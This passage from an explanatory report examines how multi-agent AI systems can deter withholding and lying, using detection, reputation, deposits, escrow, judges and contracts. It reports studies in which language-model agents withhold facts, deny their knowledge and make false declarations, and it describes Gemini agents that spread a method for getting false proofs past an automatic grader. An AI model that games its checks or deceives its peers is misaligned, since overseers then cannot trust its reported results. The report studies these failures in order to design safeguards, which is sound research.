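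### Suspicion can silence honest agents

Agents can easily raise *q* by suspecting everyone, but honest agents may then have trouble convincing anyone. Anthropic studied the opposite problem from the lying scout, using what psychologists call a hidden-profile task. Groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring or buying property. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, and only one agent knew the facts that pointed to the right one. That agent had to realise its information mattered, and the others had to trust it over an apparent consensus.

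Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. The other models' groups did so only 17 to 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Some of these failures may come from agents withholding facts when they have nothing to gain by it, as in the company game described earlier. In human groups, people often fail to mention facts that only they know, or don't press them once the group seems to agree.

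Making every agent more suspicious would help on the scout task but hurt on this one, and making them more trusting would do the reverse. But Mythos 5 did best on both tasks, so an agent can improve on both by judging more carefully whom to believe.

Listeners can also suspect an agent that has good reasons to stay silent. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) had agents judge one another's statements in Werewolf, the hidden-role game described earlier. On average, 60% of listeners called a Werewolf's statement deceptive, compared with 50% for an ordinary Villager's and 62% for the Seer's, though the Seer is on the Villagers' side. Average suspicion of the Seer fell from 57% to 49% once it had revealed what it knew. These numbers are rough, since the results table covers 324 statements and the abstract reports 7,320. The 50% figure isn't a clean measure of *e* either, because Villagers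 labelled most of their own statements deceptive, often for hedging or leaving something out.

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) found that agents that questioned an honest warning were more likely to come to harm. Four agents each chose one of four rooms. Three rooms held food, which was worth more to an agent that didn't have to share it. An agent that entered the fourth, the "death room", lost a point. Only one agent knew which room that was. When it honestly warned the others, 44% of those that questioned the warning entered the death room, compared with 21% of those that did not.

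Casey and colleagues then told all four agents that one of them knew the answer, without saying which. Deception, which in this study included silence, fell sharply in six of the eight models tested. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 90% of games to zero. Listeners also became more willing to believe honest warnings. At least one agent entered the death room in 88% of honest games before this change and in 0.4% after it.

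Once agents know that a peer has the information, they can ask for it, and silence looks suspicious, as in the sale of data with test reports. But this also gives an agent that wants to hide the information a reason to lie. The number of games with false statements about the rooms or the agent's own knowledge rose from one in 392 to 42, and in 39 of those the informed agent denied knowing anything. This may help detection, since peers can later hold a denial against the agent.

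### When agents report one another

Some agents in a large group may investigate cheating without being told to. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind asked 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. DeepMind wanted to study collaboration, not cheating. The agents could post on a public board, message one another and read every accepted proof in a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating, but only an automatic grader enforced the ban.

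The 100 agents genuinely solved 37 problems in just under an hour. Then one found a way to get false proofs past the grader. The method spread through the library, and within 27 minutes every remaining problem was marked as solved. Of the agents, 14% cheated, and about a quarter audited other agents' work, boycotted the cheaters or filed complaints. At least 60 neither cheated nor took any of these actions against cheating.

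The library helped the whistleblowers because it stored every false proof where others could inspect it. An agent that withheld a useful idea would have left no such evidence. *Q* could therefore be high for cheating and close to zero for withholding in the same system.

Having many observers raises *q*, the chance of detection, even if each notices little. Suppose 25 agents each have an independent 5% chance of spotting an offence. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. But if each also has a 1% chance of wrongly accusing an honest agent, that agent has a 22% chance of being accused. Requiring two accusers lowers this false-accusation rate, *e*, to 3%, but also lowers *q* to 36%.

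These figures are optimistic for agents that share a model, since they may all miss the same offence or make the same mistake. Requiring several accusers also doesn't protect an honest agent from a group of cheats that accuse it together. PeerReview avoids this problem by requiring evidence that any peer can check for itself, but this works only for wrong messages, not silence.

Agents also need a reason to report. Auditing takes effort and benefits the whole group, so agents may leave it to others. The DeepMind experiment shows that some agents will report anyway, but it can't show how many would if reporting meant losing a valuable trading partner.

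A correct accusation alone does not stop a cheat. In DeepMind's experiment, complaints did not change the grader, which still decided which proofs counted. A boycott can do more, but only if the cheat needs something from the agents boycotting it.

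## Repeated dealings, reputation and changing partners

A peer that catches an agent withholding can refuse to help it again. How well this threat works depends on the agent's discount factor, δ, the weight it gives to the next round relative to this one. δ also accounts for the chance that there is a next round, so it is low for an agent that cares little about the future or expects to leave soon.

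### How much future is enough

In the four-agent pool, each agent ends a round with 20 if all four contribute and 10 if none do, while a lone withholder ends with 25. Suppose the agents play repeatedly and all contribute until they catch someone withholding, after which nobody contributes again. The threat to stop is believable because an agent does best by withholding once its peers have stopped contributing.

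Withholding gains an agent 5 at once. With probability *q*, its peers detect it, and the agent then gets 10 instead of 20 in every later round. Losing 10 in the next round counts as a loss of 10δ today, losing 10 in the round after that counts as 10δ², and so on, for a total of 10δ/(1 − δ). Contributing is stable if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

*q* × 10δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, or equivalently δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 5/(10*q*)

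If an agent cares equally about all rounds, δ is the chance of another round, and δ/(1 − δ) is the average number of rounds still to come.

| Detection probability (*q*) | Smallest δ that deters withholding | Average number of further rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 10 |

Repeated dealings may deter an agent from lying to its peers but not from withholding information, because peers usually find withholding harder to prove than a false message.

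A high δ doesn't guarantee cooperation. If every agent expects the others to withhold in every round, each still does best to withhold too.

Ending contributions forever is also a drastic response when the agents may be wrong that someone withheld. If they have a 5% chance of making this mistake each round, cooperation will last 20 rounds on average. A shorter punishment can be enough to deter withholding. With δ at 0.9 and *q* at 0.25, and ignoring false alarms, a withholder loses about 6.1 on average from three rounds without contributions, more than the 5 it gained.

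### Last rounds and brief encounters

The threat stops working if the agents know which round is the last. If they know there will be ten rounds, they all withhold in round ten because they have no later contributions to lose. So they also withhold in round nine, because contributions will end in round ten whatever they do. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Language models don't all behave this way, as the steady contributions of the Qwen2.5 models showed.

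Even if a marketplace never announces a last round, its members can still leave. Suppose an agent gives the next round 90% as much weight as this one, if that round takes place, but has only a 35% chance of dealing with the same peers again. Its δ is then 0.9 × 0.35, or 0.315. This is below 1/3, so those peers couldn't deter it even if they detected every offence.

An agent that chooses when to leave can also cheat just before it goes. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) mentions a model by Tadelis in which players can sell their names when they leave, so a good record keeps its value to the end. The drawback is that the buyer gets a good record it did not earn.

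### What reputation adds

Reputation lets strangers punish an agent for what others report about it. Suppose an agent is 90% likely to play another round with somebody but only 10% likely to stay with the same three peers, and it never meets them again once they separate. If only those peers can punish it, its δ is 0.1, which is too low to deter it. If everyone it meets knows its record, δ is 0.9, and a *q* of 0.06 is enough. However, *q* must then include the chance that a report reaches the agent's next partners and that they believe it.

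Friedman and Resnick study a large population whose members meet in random pairs each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Some members leave after every round, and the same number of newcomers replace them. A public record shows what every identity has done.

If nobody can change identity and no more than half the members leave each round, a simple rule can sustain full cooperation. Members cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the previous round, and defect against anyone who broke it. The record has to show why an agent refused to cooperate, because a count of refusals alone would not distinguish an agent that broke the rule from one that followed it by punishing a cheat.

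Getting people to report honestly is another problem. Friedman and Resnick note that eBay's founder had to urge users to post negative comments, apparently because they feared getting one in return. After one sale went wrong, the seller sent the buyer more than the purchase price and asked him not to post a negative comment. If cheats can pay or frighten their victims into not complaining, *q* falls even when the victims know exactly what happened.

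### Shedding a bad name

Reputation also requires lasting identities. Whitewashing means escaping a bad record by returning under a new identity, and a software agent may need only a new account to do it. Under the simple rule above, an agent could defect, change its name and regain its peers' trust as a newcomer.

Members of the population could respond to any defection by never cooperating with anyone again, which would make whitewashing pointless. But a single malicious member or accidental error would then end cooperation for everyone, and a large population will have an error in almost every round.

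Friedman and Resnick's alternative is to impose dues on newcomers. Veterans with clean records sometimes defect against newcomers, who cooperate anyway. An agent that cheats and returns under a new name, which is called whitewashing, faces the dues again, so it does better to protect its old name. If a tenth of the members leave each round, veterans have to defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers to deter whitewashing.

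Each of these defections cuts the total gain from 2 to 1. If α is the share of members that leave each round, the average loss is α/(2 − α) of the possible gain. That is 0.5% when 1% leave, 5% when 10% leave and 11% when 20% leave. Distrust of newcomers therefore does the most harm in networks where membership changes fastest. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does much better than this in a large population where mistakes are rare but do happen.

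An entry cost has a similar effect. Suppose detection is certain in the four-agent example, but peers trust every newcomer. An agent can gain 5 by withholding and then return under a new name, so a new identity must cost at least 5 to deter it. If the agent doesn't pay until the next round, the minimum rises to 5/δ. If *q* is only 0.25, a cheating agent needs a new identity a quarter as often, so each one must cost at least 20.

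Honest newcomers also have to pay the entry cost. Joining the pool raises an agent's payoff by 10 per round, so with an entry cost of 5 it has a net gain after one round. With an entry cost of 20, it has to stay for more than two rounds to gain anything, and an agent that wants the pool for a single job will not join.

A single fee also affects rich and poor differently. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, players stay for ten rounds on average, and money matters 100 times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones. Cheating gains a player one point, so the fee has to be at least 100 to deter the wealthy. But a poor player would gain only about 10 points from an average stay, so it would never join. A refundable deposit would be easier on honest members, but someone has to decide who forfeits it.

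Friedman and Resnick also propose a way to prevent whitewashing without a fee. A trusted intermediary gives each person one identifier for a given setting, such as a marketplace, and never issues a second. Members then distrust anyone who doesn't use such an identifier. The intermediary can certify an identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. This is like signing a sealed envelope that contains a letter and carbon paper, so that the signature is copied onto the letter but the signer can't read it.

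For AI agents, the identifier would probably have to belong to the owner. Anyone can copy a program, so a limit of one identifier per program would not prevent much.

### Many names at once

An agent can also use several identities at once, perhaps to praise itself or to pose as the two or more independent accusers that peers require before they punish anyone. Douceur argues in *The Sybil Attack* that such attacks are always possible in a large network without a trusted authority to check identities, except under unrealistic conditions.

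Peers could try to expose fake identities by giving every identity a hard puzzle with a short time limit, on the assumption that one computer can't solve several at once. But an attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can present 1,000 identities. If peers don't test all identities at the same time, even a weak attacker can solve one puzzle after another and create any number of identities.

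Fake identities can still get in when existing members must vouch for newcomers. If each newcomer needs 20 members to vouch for it, any 20 colluding members can vouch for an unlimited number of fakes. Even without accomplices, if 100 honest members test newcomers at different times, one weak attacker can present a different identity to each group of 20 and get five accepted.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* identifies certification by a trusted authority as the most common remedy. The authority must ensure that each entity gets exactly one identity, which in practice requires a manual or in-person check. It must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

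The same difficulty applies to registries of AI agents, such as those in the ERC-8004 protocol. A registry can give an identity a lasting public record, but it doesn't show whether two identities have the same owner, or whether a new identity belongs to someone who cheated under an earlier one. Someone has to check the owners or charge for each entry, and a charge only limits how many fake identities an attacker can afford.

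### Reciprocity and trust scores in file sharing

File-sharing software can deter free-riding without a reputation system. *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (Cohen, 2003) describes a network based on a version of tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying a partner's last move. People downloading the same file send one another the pieces they already have. Each person's program uploads to a fixed number of peers, normally four. Every ten seconds, it reconsiders which peers to upload to, favouring those that have recently sent it data fastest.

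The program also uploads to one peer regardless of what that peer has sent, and picks a new one every 30 seconds. This gives newcomers a start and helps the program find better partners. Because the program looks back only about 20 seconds, it needs very little memory, and a whitewasher gains little more than another chance at a free upload. But the last-round problem remains, since people often stop uploading as soon as they have the whole file.

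In *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues showed that BitTorrent has another weakness because its fast peers upload more than they need to. In their model, a peer that sent about 14 kilobytes per second to another was almost certain to get data in return, so anything more was surplus. BitTorrent's rule therefore pushes users to upload something, but not more than the minimum that gets data in return. The researchers wrote a program called BitTyrant that chooses its partners and upload rates to get as much data as possible for what it sends. On real networks, it improved performance by a median of 70% for a user who could upload 1 megabit per second. If everyone used such a program, average performance could fall, because downloads depend heavily on the surplus from fast peers.

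Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed a system that combines everyone's experience. Its purpose is to steer users away from peers that supply fake files. It calculates scores as follows:

1. Each peer subtracts its unsatisfactory downloads from its satisfactory ones for every other peer, and changes any negative result to zero.
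2. It divides these results by their total, so that the trust it gives to others adds up to 1.
3. The system adds up the trust that each peer receives, giving more weight to the opinions of peers with high scores. It repeats this step until the scores settle.
4. Each time, it reserves a share of all trust, *a*, for a few peers known to be honest, such as the network's founders.

If *c_ji* is the trust that peer *j* gives peer *i*, and *p_i* is peer *i*'s part of the reserved share, peer *i*'s score is:

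*t_i* = (1 − *a*)(*c_1i* *t_1* + … + *c_ni* *t_n*) + *a* *p_i*

Suppose two cheats, D and E, give all their trust to each other, and *a* is 0.2. If no honest peer trusts them, their combined score shrinks by a fifth at each step and approaches zero. Without the reserved share, they would keep whatever trust they started with. Now suppose D supplies good files to an honest peer, B, until B gives D a tenth of its trust. B's trust alone would give D a score equal to 8% of B's, but because D and E pass trust back and forth, their combined score reaches 40% of B's.

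Kamvar and colleagues simulated networks in which up to 70% of peers independently supplied fake files. Their scoring system, EigenTrust, cut fake files to about 10% of downloads, and most of those came from honest peers' mistakes. They acknowledge that a group controlling more than 40% of the network could corrupt the scores, because peers settle disagreements about scores by majority vote. A single attacker with thousands of identities could do this, so they recommend making it harder to join. The system also fails if a cheat is among the peers that everyone trusts from the start, so someone has to choose those peers carefully.

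Whitewashing gains a peer nothing in EigenTrust, because newcomers start with a score of zero, the lowest possible. But newcomers therefore look the same as cheats. To give newcomers a chance, the system picks a peer with a score of zero 10% of the time, even though some of these peers will supply fake files.

### Choosing partners

In the four-agent example, ending all contributions hurts three innocent agents along with the withholder. If the three can expel the withholder instead, they pool 30 hours, which double to 60, and still get 20 each, so they lose nothing by carrying out the threat. The expelled agent gets 10 by working alone, so it loses as much as before, and the threshold for δ stays the same. However, an expelled agent loses nothing if it can immediately join another trusting group, unless that group can see its record.

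*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) tested partner choice on people. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Nice guys can finish first* (2011), nearly 800 online volunteers took part in groups of 20 to 30. Each round, players could either pay to give points to everyone they were linked to or do nothing. They could not reward some neighbours and punish others, so they could act against one person only by cutting the link.

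Cooperation declined when the researchers shuffled the network every round, kept it fixed or let players change their links only rarely. When players could change links often, cooperation stayed high, and they tended to drop selfish partners and connect with generous ones. The Harvard Gazette reports that selfish players were twice as likely to become cooperative after others shunned them.

*Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (Shirado, Fu and colleagues, 2013) studied 1,529 people in 90 networks and found that they cooperated most when the links between them changed at an intermediate rate. When links changed too slowly, people kept many of them, even with defectors. Software agents could change partners far faster than people, so the best rate for them may be quite different.

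### Language-model agents with reputations

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) combined reputation with partner choice in a system called RepuNet and tested it with 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent described its partner's reputation in words and scored it from −1 to 1. The agent also assessed its own reputation, decided whether to keep the connection and could gossip about its partner to others.

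The agents faced three situations: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme that inconvenienced those who joined, and an investment in which a trustee doubled an investor's money and could then break an agreement about how to divide it. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
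|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little once agents could form reputations from their own encounters. One reason may be that 20 agents meet one another fairly often. An agent in a large network of strangers would depend more on others' reports. The gossip also contained few warnings, and in the energy-saving situation about 90% of it was positive, unlike human gossip.

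RepuNet has agents reflect on their own reputations after each encounter. This alone might make them behave better, so fear of losing partners may not be the only reason for reputation's large effect. The experiment can't separate the two effects because it removed agents' views of themselves and of one another at the same time.

Some of the 20 agents also started with instructions to put the group first. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) criticises this reliance on altruistic agents and studies gossip among agents that are all self-interested. Its agents exchange free-form messages instead of numerical scores, so they can explain the circumstances behind a peer's conduct. Friedman and Resnick's rule requires such explanations to distinguish an agent that punishes a cheat from the cheat.

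A record of honesty had a different effect in a more hostile setting. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 GPT-5-mini agents play a game of up to 40 turns on a fixed network, each with about five neighbours. The agents built up industry and military forces and could attack neighbours to steal industrial capacity. Their activity depleted a shared natural environment, and they all lost if it ran out. In some versions, agents could declare whom they would attack next.

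Agents made false declarations 44% of the time without permission to lie and 65% of the time with it. They often threatened attacks that they didn't carry out, or named one target and attacked another. They promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4 to 2% of cases. Some of the false declarations may have been honest plans that agents changed after seeing their neighbours' declarations.

The researchers then showed agents how often each neighbour's past declarations had been true. This barely changed the overall rate of lying or the number of attacks, but it made broken promises of peace even rarer. The share of games that ended with the environment exhausted fell from 13% to zero. Among agents without permission to lie, the average share of the environment left at the end rose from 40% to 54%. These gains may not carry over to other settings, because the researchers had falsely told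 the agents that they could restore the environment.

The records may have helped agents judge which declarations to believe but given them little reason to be truthful. An empty threat does a neighbour less harm than a broken promise of peace, so it may provoke less retaliation. The network was also fixed, so an agent with a long record of false declarations kept all its surviving neighbours, whereas RepuNet's agents could cut ties with peers they distrusted.

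## Payments, deposits and contracts that deter

A bad reputation deters an agent only if its future partners will know about it. Payments, deposits and contracts can deter agents that will never meet again, because they leave an agent worse off within a single deal if it lies or breaks a promise.

### Bids that nobody gains by distorting

Suppose a telephone asks three long-distance carriers for a price each time its owner makes a call, then picks the lowest bid. The lowest prices the carriers can accept are 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute.

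If the phone pays the winner what it bid, the 18-cent carrier has a reason to ask for more than 18 cents. It might bid 21 cents, guessing that no rival will go below 22. It would then lose the call to the 20-cent carrier, although it could have carried the call more cheaply. Every carrier would also have a reason to spend money on guessing its rivals' costs.

Second-price bidding removes that reason by paying the winner the second-lowest bid. If all three carriers bid honestly, the 18-cent carrier wins and receives 20 cents. Its bid affects only whether it wins, because the lowest rival bid, *r*, sets the price.

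- If the carrier bids 21 instead of 18, the outcome changes only when *r* is between 18 and 21. The carrier then loses a call that would have earned it *r* − 18.
- If it bids 15, the outcome changes only when *r* is between 15 and 18. The carrier then wins a call that pays less than it can accept.

Honest bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, and a carrier doesn't need to know anything about its rivals. The caller pays 20 cents instead of 18, but this premium tends to shrink as more carriers compete.

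The Clarke tax applies the same idea to decisions that affect a whole group. Suppose four agents must decide whether a shared machine runs job X or job Y. Each declares how much its preferred job is worth to it, and the machine runs the job with the higher total. An agent pays a tax only if its declaration changed the result, and the tax equals the net loss to the others.

| Agent | Preferred job | Declared value | Tax |
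|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 10 | 6 |
| B | Y | 4 | 0 |
| C | Y | 3 | 0 |
| D | X | 1 | 0 |

Job X wins by 11 to 7. Without A, job Y would have won by 7 to 1, so A pays a tax of 6 and gains 4 overall. A can't lower its tax by claiming a smaller value, because the tax depends only on what the others declared. If A claimed less than 6, it would lose the vote and its gain of 4. B could win the vote for Y by claiming more than 8, but it would owe a tax of 8 for a job it values at 4.

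According to Zlotkin and Rosenschein, Ephrati and Rosenschein used the Clarke tax to let agents reach joint decisions without negotiating. The drawback is that the tax has to leave the group. If B, C and D shared A's tax equally, B could raise its claim from 4 to 6, which would increase A's tax to 8 and B's share from 2 to 2.67. Sending the tax outside the group removes this incentive to exaggerate, but it leaves the four agents with 11 − 6 = 5 between them, less than the 7 they would have had from job Y.

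Both rules also require agents to make payments. All-or-nothing deals don't, but they only work for dividing up tasks.

### The limits of honest bidding

In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no rule for trade between one buyer and one seller with private price limits can simultaneously make honesty each side's best strategy, produce every worthwhile trade, leave both sides free to refuse, and avoid a subsidy. The result holds when it is uncertain whether the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

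Suppose A's value for a data set and B's cost of supplying it are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A rule like the Clarke tax would charge A the cost B declares and pay B the value A declares. If A's value is 8 and B's cost is 3, A pays 3 and B receives 8. Each gains 5, but an outsider has to supply the missing 5. The average subsidy over all encounters is 1.67. Without a subsidy, the best possible rule allows a trade only when A's value exceeds B's cost by at least 2.5, which achieves 84% of the possible gain. The telephone auction avoids the problem because the caller will place the call anyway, so only the carriers have something to hide.

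Collusion also defeats second-price bidding. The 20-cent carrier could agree to bid 22.9 cents. The 18-cent carrier would then receive 22.9 cents instead of 20 and share the extra with its partner. The partner has no reason to break the agreement, since it would have lost the call anyway. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, review the infrastructure for trade between agents and note that the classical guarantees against lying do not extend to separate participants that collude. Penalties can help if someone detects the collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a simulation of pricing programs that learned by trial and error, in which collusion fell sharply as the penalty rose and almost disappeared when the penalty was large.

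A seller may also be able to change what language-model bidders think an item is worth. Sun and colleagues analyse a sales pitch that raises every bid by the same amount, so that the same bidder wins but pays more. Suppose a data set is worth 100 to one agent's owner and 90 to another's, and a pitch persuades both agents to bid 15 too much. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the losing bid of 105 for something worth 100 to its owner. Second-price bidding removes the reason to misstate a value, but it can't correct an agent's mistaken estimate of that value.

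These rules also cover only what agents report, not what they deliver afterwards. A carrier that bid honestly may still put the call on a bad line, and an agent that won a job with an honest bid may hand in poor work.

### How large a deposit must be

A deposit gives an agent something to lose by withholding. Suppose each agent in the four-agent pool puts down a deposit *D* before the round and gets it back unless its peers catch it withholding. If they catch a withholding agent with probability *q*, the agent gains 5 by withholding but loses *qD* on average. Deterring it requires *qD* to be at least 5, so if *q* is 0.25, the deposit must be at least 20. An entry cost of 20 would also deter withholding, but honest agents wouldn't get it back.

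Honest agents will sometimes lose their deposits by mistake. If peers falsely accuse an honest agent with probability *e*, then contributing has an average loss of *eD*, and only the difference between the two losses deters withholding:

(*q* − *e*)*D* ≥ 5, or equivalently *D* ≥ 5/(*q* − *e*)

When *q* is 0.25 and *e* is 5%, the minimum deposit rises from 20 to 25, and an honest agent loses an average of 1.25 per round.

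| Detection probability (*q*) | Minimum deposit if *e* is 0 | Minimum deposit if *e* is 5% | Honest agent's average loss per round if *e* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 11.1 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 100 | No deposit is enough | – |

If *q* fell below 0.075, an honest agent would lose more to mistaken forfeits than the 10 a round it gains by joining the pool, so it would do better to work alone.

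*BE-CTDE* (2026) describes a scheme that divides part of the forfeited deposits among the agents that nobody has accused. This would compensate honest agents for some mistakes, but it could also give them a reason to accuse one another falsely.

The deposit can be smaller if an agent caught withholding also loses what it gained. In *BE-CTDE*, an agent does better by being honest when *q* is greater than the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the deposit. With a gain of 5 and a *q* of 0.25, the deposit must exceed 15. The prospect of future dealings can also replace part of the deposit. If the four agents have a δ of 0.5, the threat of ending all contributions is worth 2.5 on average, half of what is needed, and a deposit of 10 covers the rest.

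A deposit large enough to deter a new agent may be too small once others trust it. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, point out that a good reputation brings an agent more business and therefore more to steal. In their model, the market requires a stake proportional to the value an agent handles and confiscates it after misconduct. Suppose an agent handling 100 could steal 60 or earn an honest fee of 5, and could return under a new name at no cost. The stake must be at least 55 to remove the immediate gain from stealing. If locking up the money costs the agent 5% of the stake, the minimum rises to about 58, because that cost makes honest work less profitable.

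The cost of locking up money for deposits may exclude many honest agents. *AgentCity* (2026), which proposes a system of rules for agent economies, bases the deposit on the value at risk divided by the probability of detection, and recommends tripling the result in case that probability is misestimated. It calculates a deposit of $376,259 for one high-risk task. The agent gets the money back after doing the job, but locking up even $324,000 costs it about $89 a day, while the computing for a task typically costs between 10 cents and a dollar. Only owners who can raise capital cheaply could afford such jobs.

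*AgentCity* suggests that small agents could pool their stakes, but pooling may weaken the deterrent. If ten agents shared a stake equally, one that cheated would lose only a tenth of what the pool forfeited, unless the other nine could make it repay them.

### Who judges, and who holds the deposit

An agent that pays another agent for bad work has little recourse. According to *RAILS* (2026), trade between agents has no chargebacks or consumer protection. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance on who will hold the money and who will decide whether to release it.

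If one side holds the deposit, it has a reason to claim a breach and keep the money. The usual solution is escrow, in which a neutral party or a blockchain program holds the money. Gatta and colleagues describe a proposed standard, ERC-8183, that provides such a program. A client locks up the payment, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator approves or rejects it. The program then pays the provider or refunds the client.

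Under ERC-8183, the program follows the evaluator's verdict without checking the quality of the work. The client can choose the evaluator, and the evaluator doesn't have to put down a deposit. If the evaluator never answers, the client gets its money back after the deadline and an honest provider gets nothing.

Sun and colleagues tested this escrow program on jobs with results that software could check. They designed the test cases to expose faults, so the findings don't measure how often such faults occur in practice.

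| Who decides | Bad work paid | Good work paid |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator, as it likes | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| An automatic check that only the evaluator can start | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| An automatic check that the provider can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

An automatic check prevented payment for bad work, but an honest provider could still go unpaid if the evaluator didn't run it.

Many jobs have no automatic check, so agents may ask a language model to judge the work. Sun and colleagues had models judge 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness, 48 above the passing mark and 72 below it. The smallest Qwen3.5 model tested, with 2 billion parameters, approved 57 of the 72 poor answers and failed to approve 4 of the 48 good ones. The 9-billion-parameter version approved only 19 poor answers but failed to approve 19 good ones.

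If the larger model's accuracy carried over to judging withholding in the four-agent pool, *q* would be 0.74 and *e* would be 0.40. The minimum deposit would be only about 15, but an honest agent would lose nearly 6 a round, more than half of what it gains by joining the pool. The judge could therefore be too inaccurate to use even though it would catch most cheats.

Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. When the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and a Gemma model both had to approve an answer, they approved 17 poor ones. Adding a third model and deciding by majority doubled the number to 34. Requiring all three to approve reduced it to 13, but the committee also approved fewer good answers. An extra judge helps little if it makes the same mistakes as the others. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.2, averaging 100 judges reduces random error only about as much as averaging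 five independent ones.

A cheat might also bribe the judges. Sun and colleagues consider approvals that need *t* votes, where a judge who votes falsely loses its deposit with probability *q*. They show that each judge's deposit must exceed *g*/(*tq*) to deter a bribe by someone who would gain *g*. If the gain is 60, three votes are needed and *q* is 0.5, each judge must deposit more than 40. But when the quality of work is a matter of opinion, there may never be enough evidence to prove that a vote was false. Penalizing only false approvals could also encourage judges to reject anything doubtful.

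### Binding contracts

Agents can also agree in advance to change their own payoffs. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies contracts among agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. A contract specifies transfers of reward between agents that depend on what happens. One agent proposes it, and any agent can veto it. Once all have accepted, the system makes the transfers automatically, but the agents can still act as they like.

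One example applies a contract to a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. The contract requires a defector to pay the other agent 1.5.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **A defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Under the contract, each agent does better by 0.5 if it cooperates, whatever the other agent does. If both defect, the two payments cancel out. Both agents have a reason to sign, since each would lose 2 without the contract and loses only 1 with it.

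Under a contract, an agent can also be paid to do something that isn't in its own interest. In one simulation, an ambulance is stuck behind cars that are approaching a merge. Each moment of delay carries a penalty of 100 for the ambulance and only 1 for a car. No car would give way for nothing, but the ambulance can offer to pay the cars for staying behind it.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that every equilibrium without empty threats (threats an agent would not want to carry out) produces the highest possible total reward if one agent proposes the contract, the agents can see everything relevant, and a wide enough range of contracts is available. However, the proposer takes the entire gain. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it could charge the other agent 1 for the contract. The other agent would then lose 2, the same as without a deal, while the proposer would lose nothing. The result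 no longer holds if several agents can make proposals. That arrangement might seem fairer, but the total reward may fall short of the maximum.

Enforcing a contract also requires knowing who did what. Christoffersen and colleagues assume that the system can see each agent's actions or can infer from later events who deviated. In a real network, detection may be much less certain. If a breach triggers payment only a quarter of the time, the payment has to be four times as large to deter equally well.

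The researchers tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. They compared agents that could use contracts with agents that trained separately and with agents that could reward one another but not commit to doing so in advance. Contracts produced higher total rewards than both alternatives in almost every case. They reached the best possible total in the prisoner's dilemma, and in the more complex games they usually matched or beat a single controller trained to run all the agents. The exception was a two-agent harvesting game where the agents had so much room that they hardly got in each other's way. The researchers designed each game's contract terms by hand, which would be harder in an open marketplace where agents trade many kinds of goods.

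### Telling the weaker party

A designer can sometimes prevent opportunism without changing agents' payoffs, by telling the weaker party what it doesn't know, such as that a cup for sale is broken. Luo, Knobbout and Meyer (2018) propose this method in *Eliminating Opportunism using an Epistemic Mechanism*.

The designer often doesn't know what the agents value, so it has to reveal enough to prevent opportunism under every plausible set of values. It may have to reveal more when more sets of values are plausible.

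Disclosure reduces privacy, and the other agent may be entitled to keep the information secret. Luo and colleagues therefore look for disclosures that remove the opportunity for opportunism without breaking privacy rules, and they prove results that help a designer check whether one exists. Sometimes a limited disclosure is enough. For example, a marketplace could tell a buyer that a data set is more than a month old without naming its source. No such disclosure exists for the nearly bankrupt shop described earlier, because any warning strong enough to stop a supplier from giving it credit would also reveal that it was in trouble.

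This method needs no fines or deposits, but it works only if someone other than the seller knows the relevant fact. It also can't prevent free-riding in the four-agent pool, because that free-riding doesn't depend on anyone being uninformed.

### How the deterrents compare

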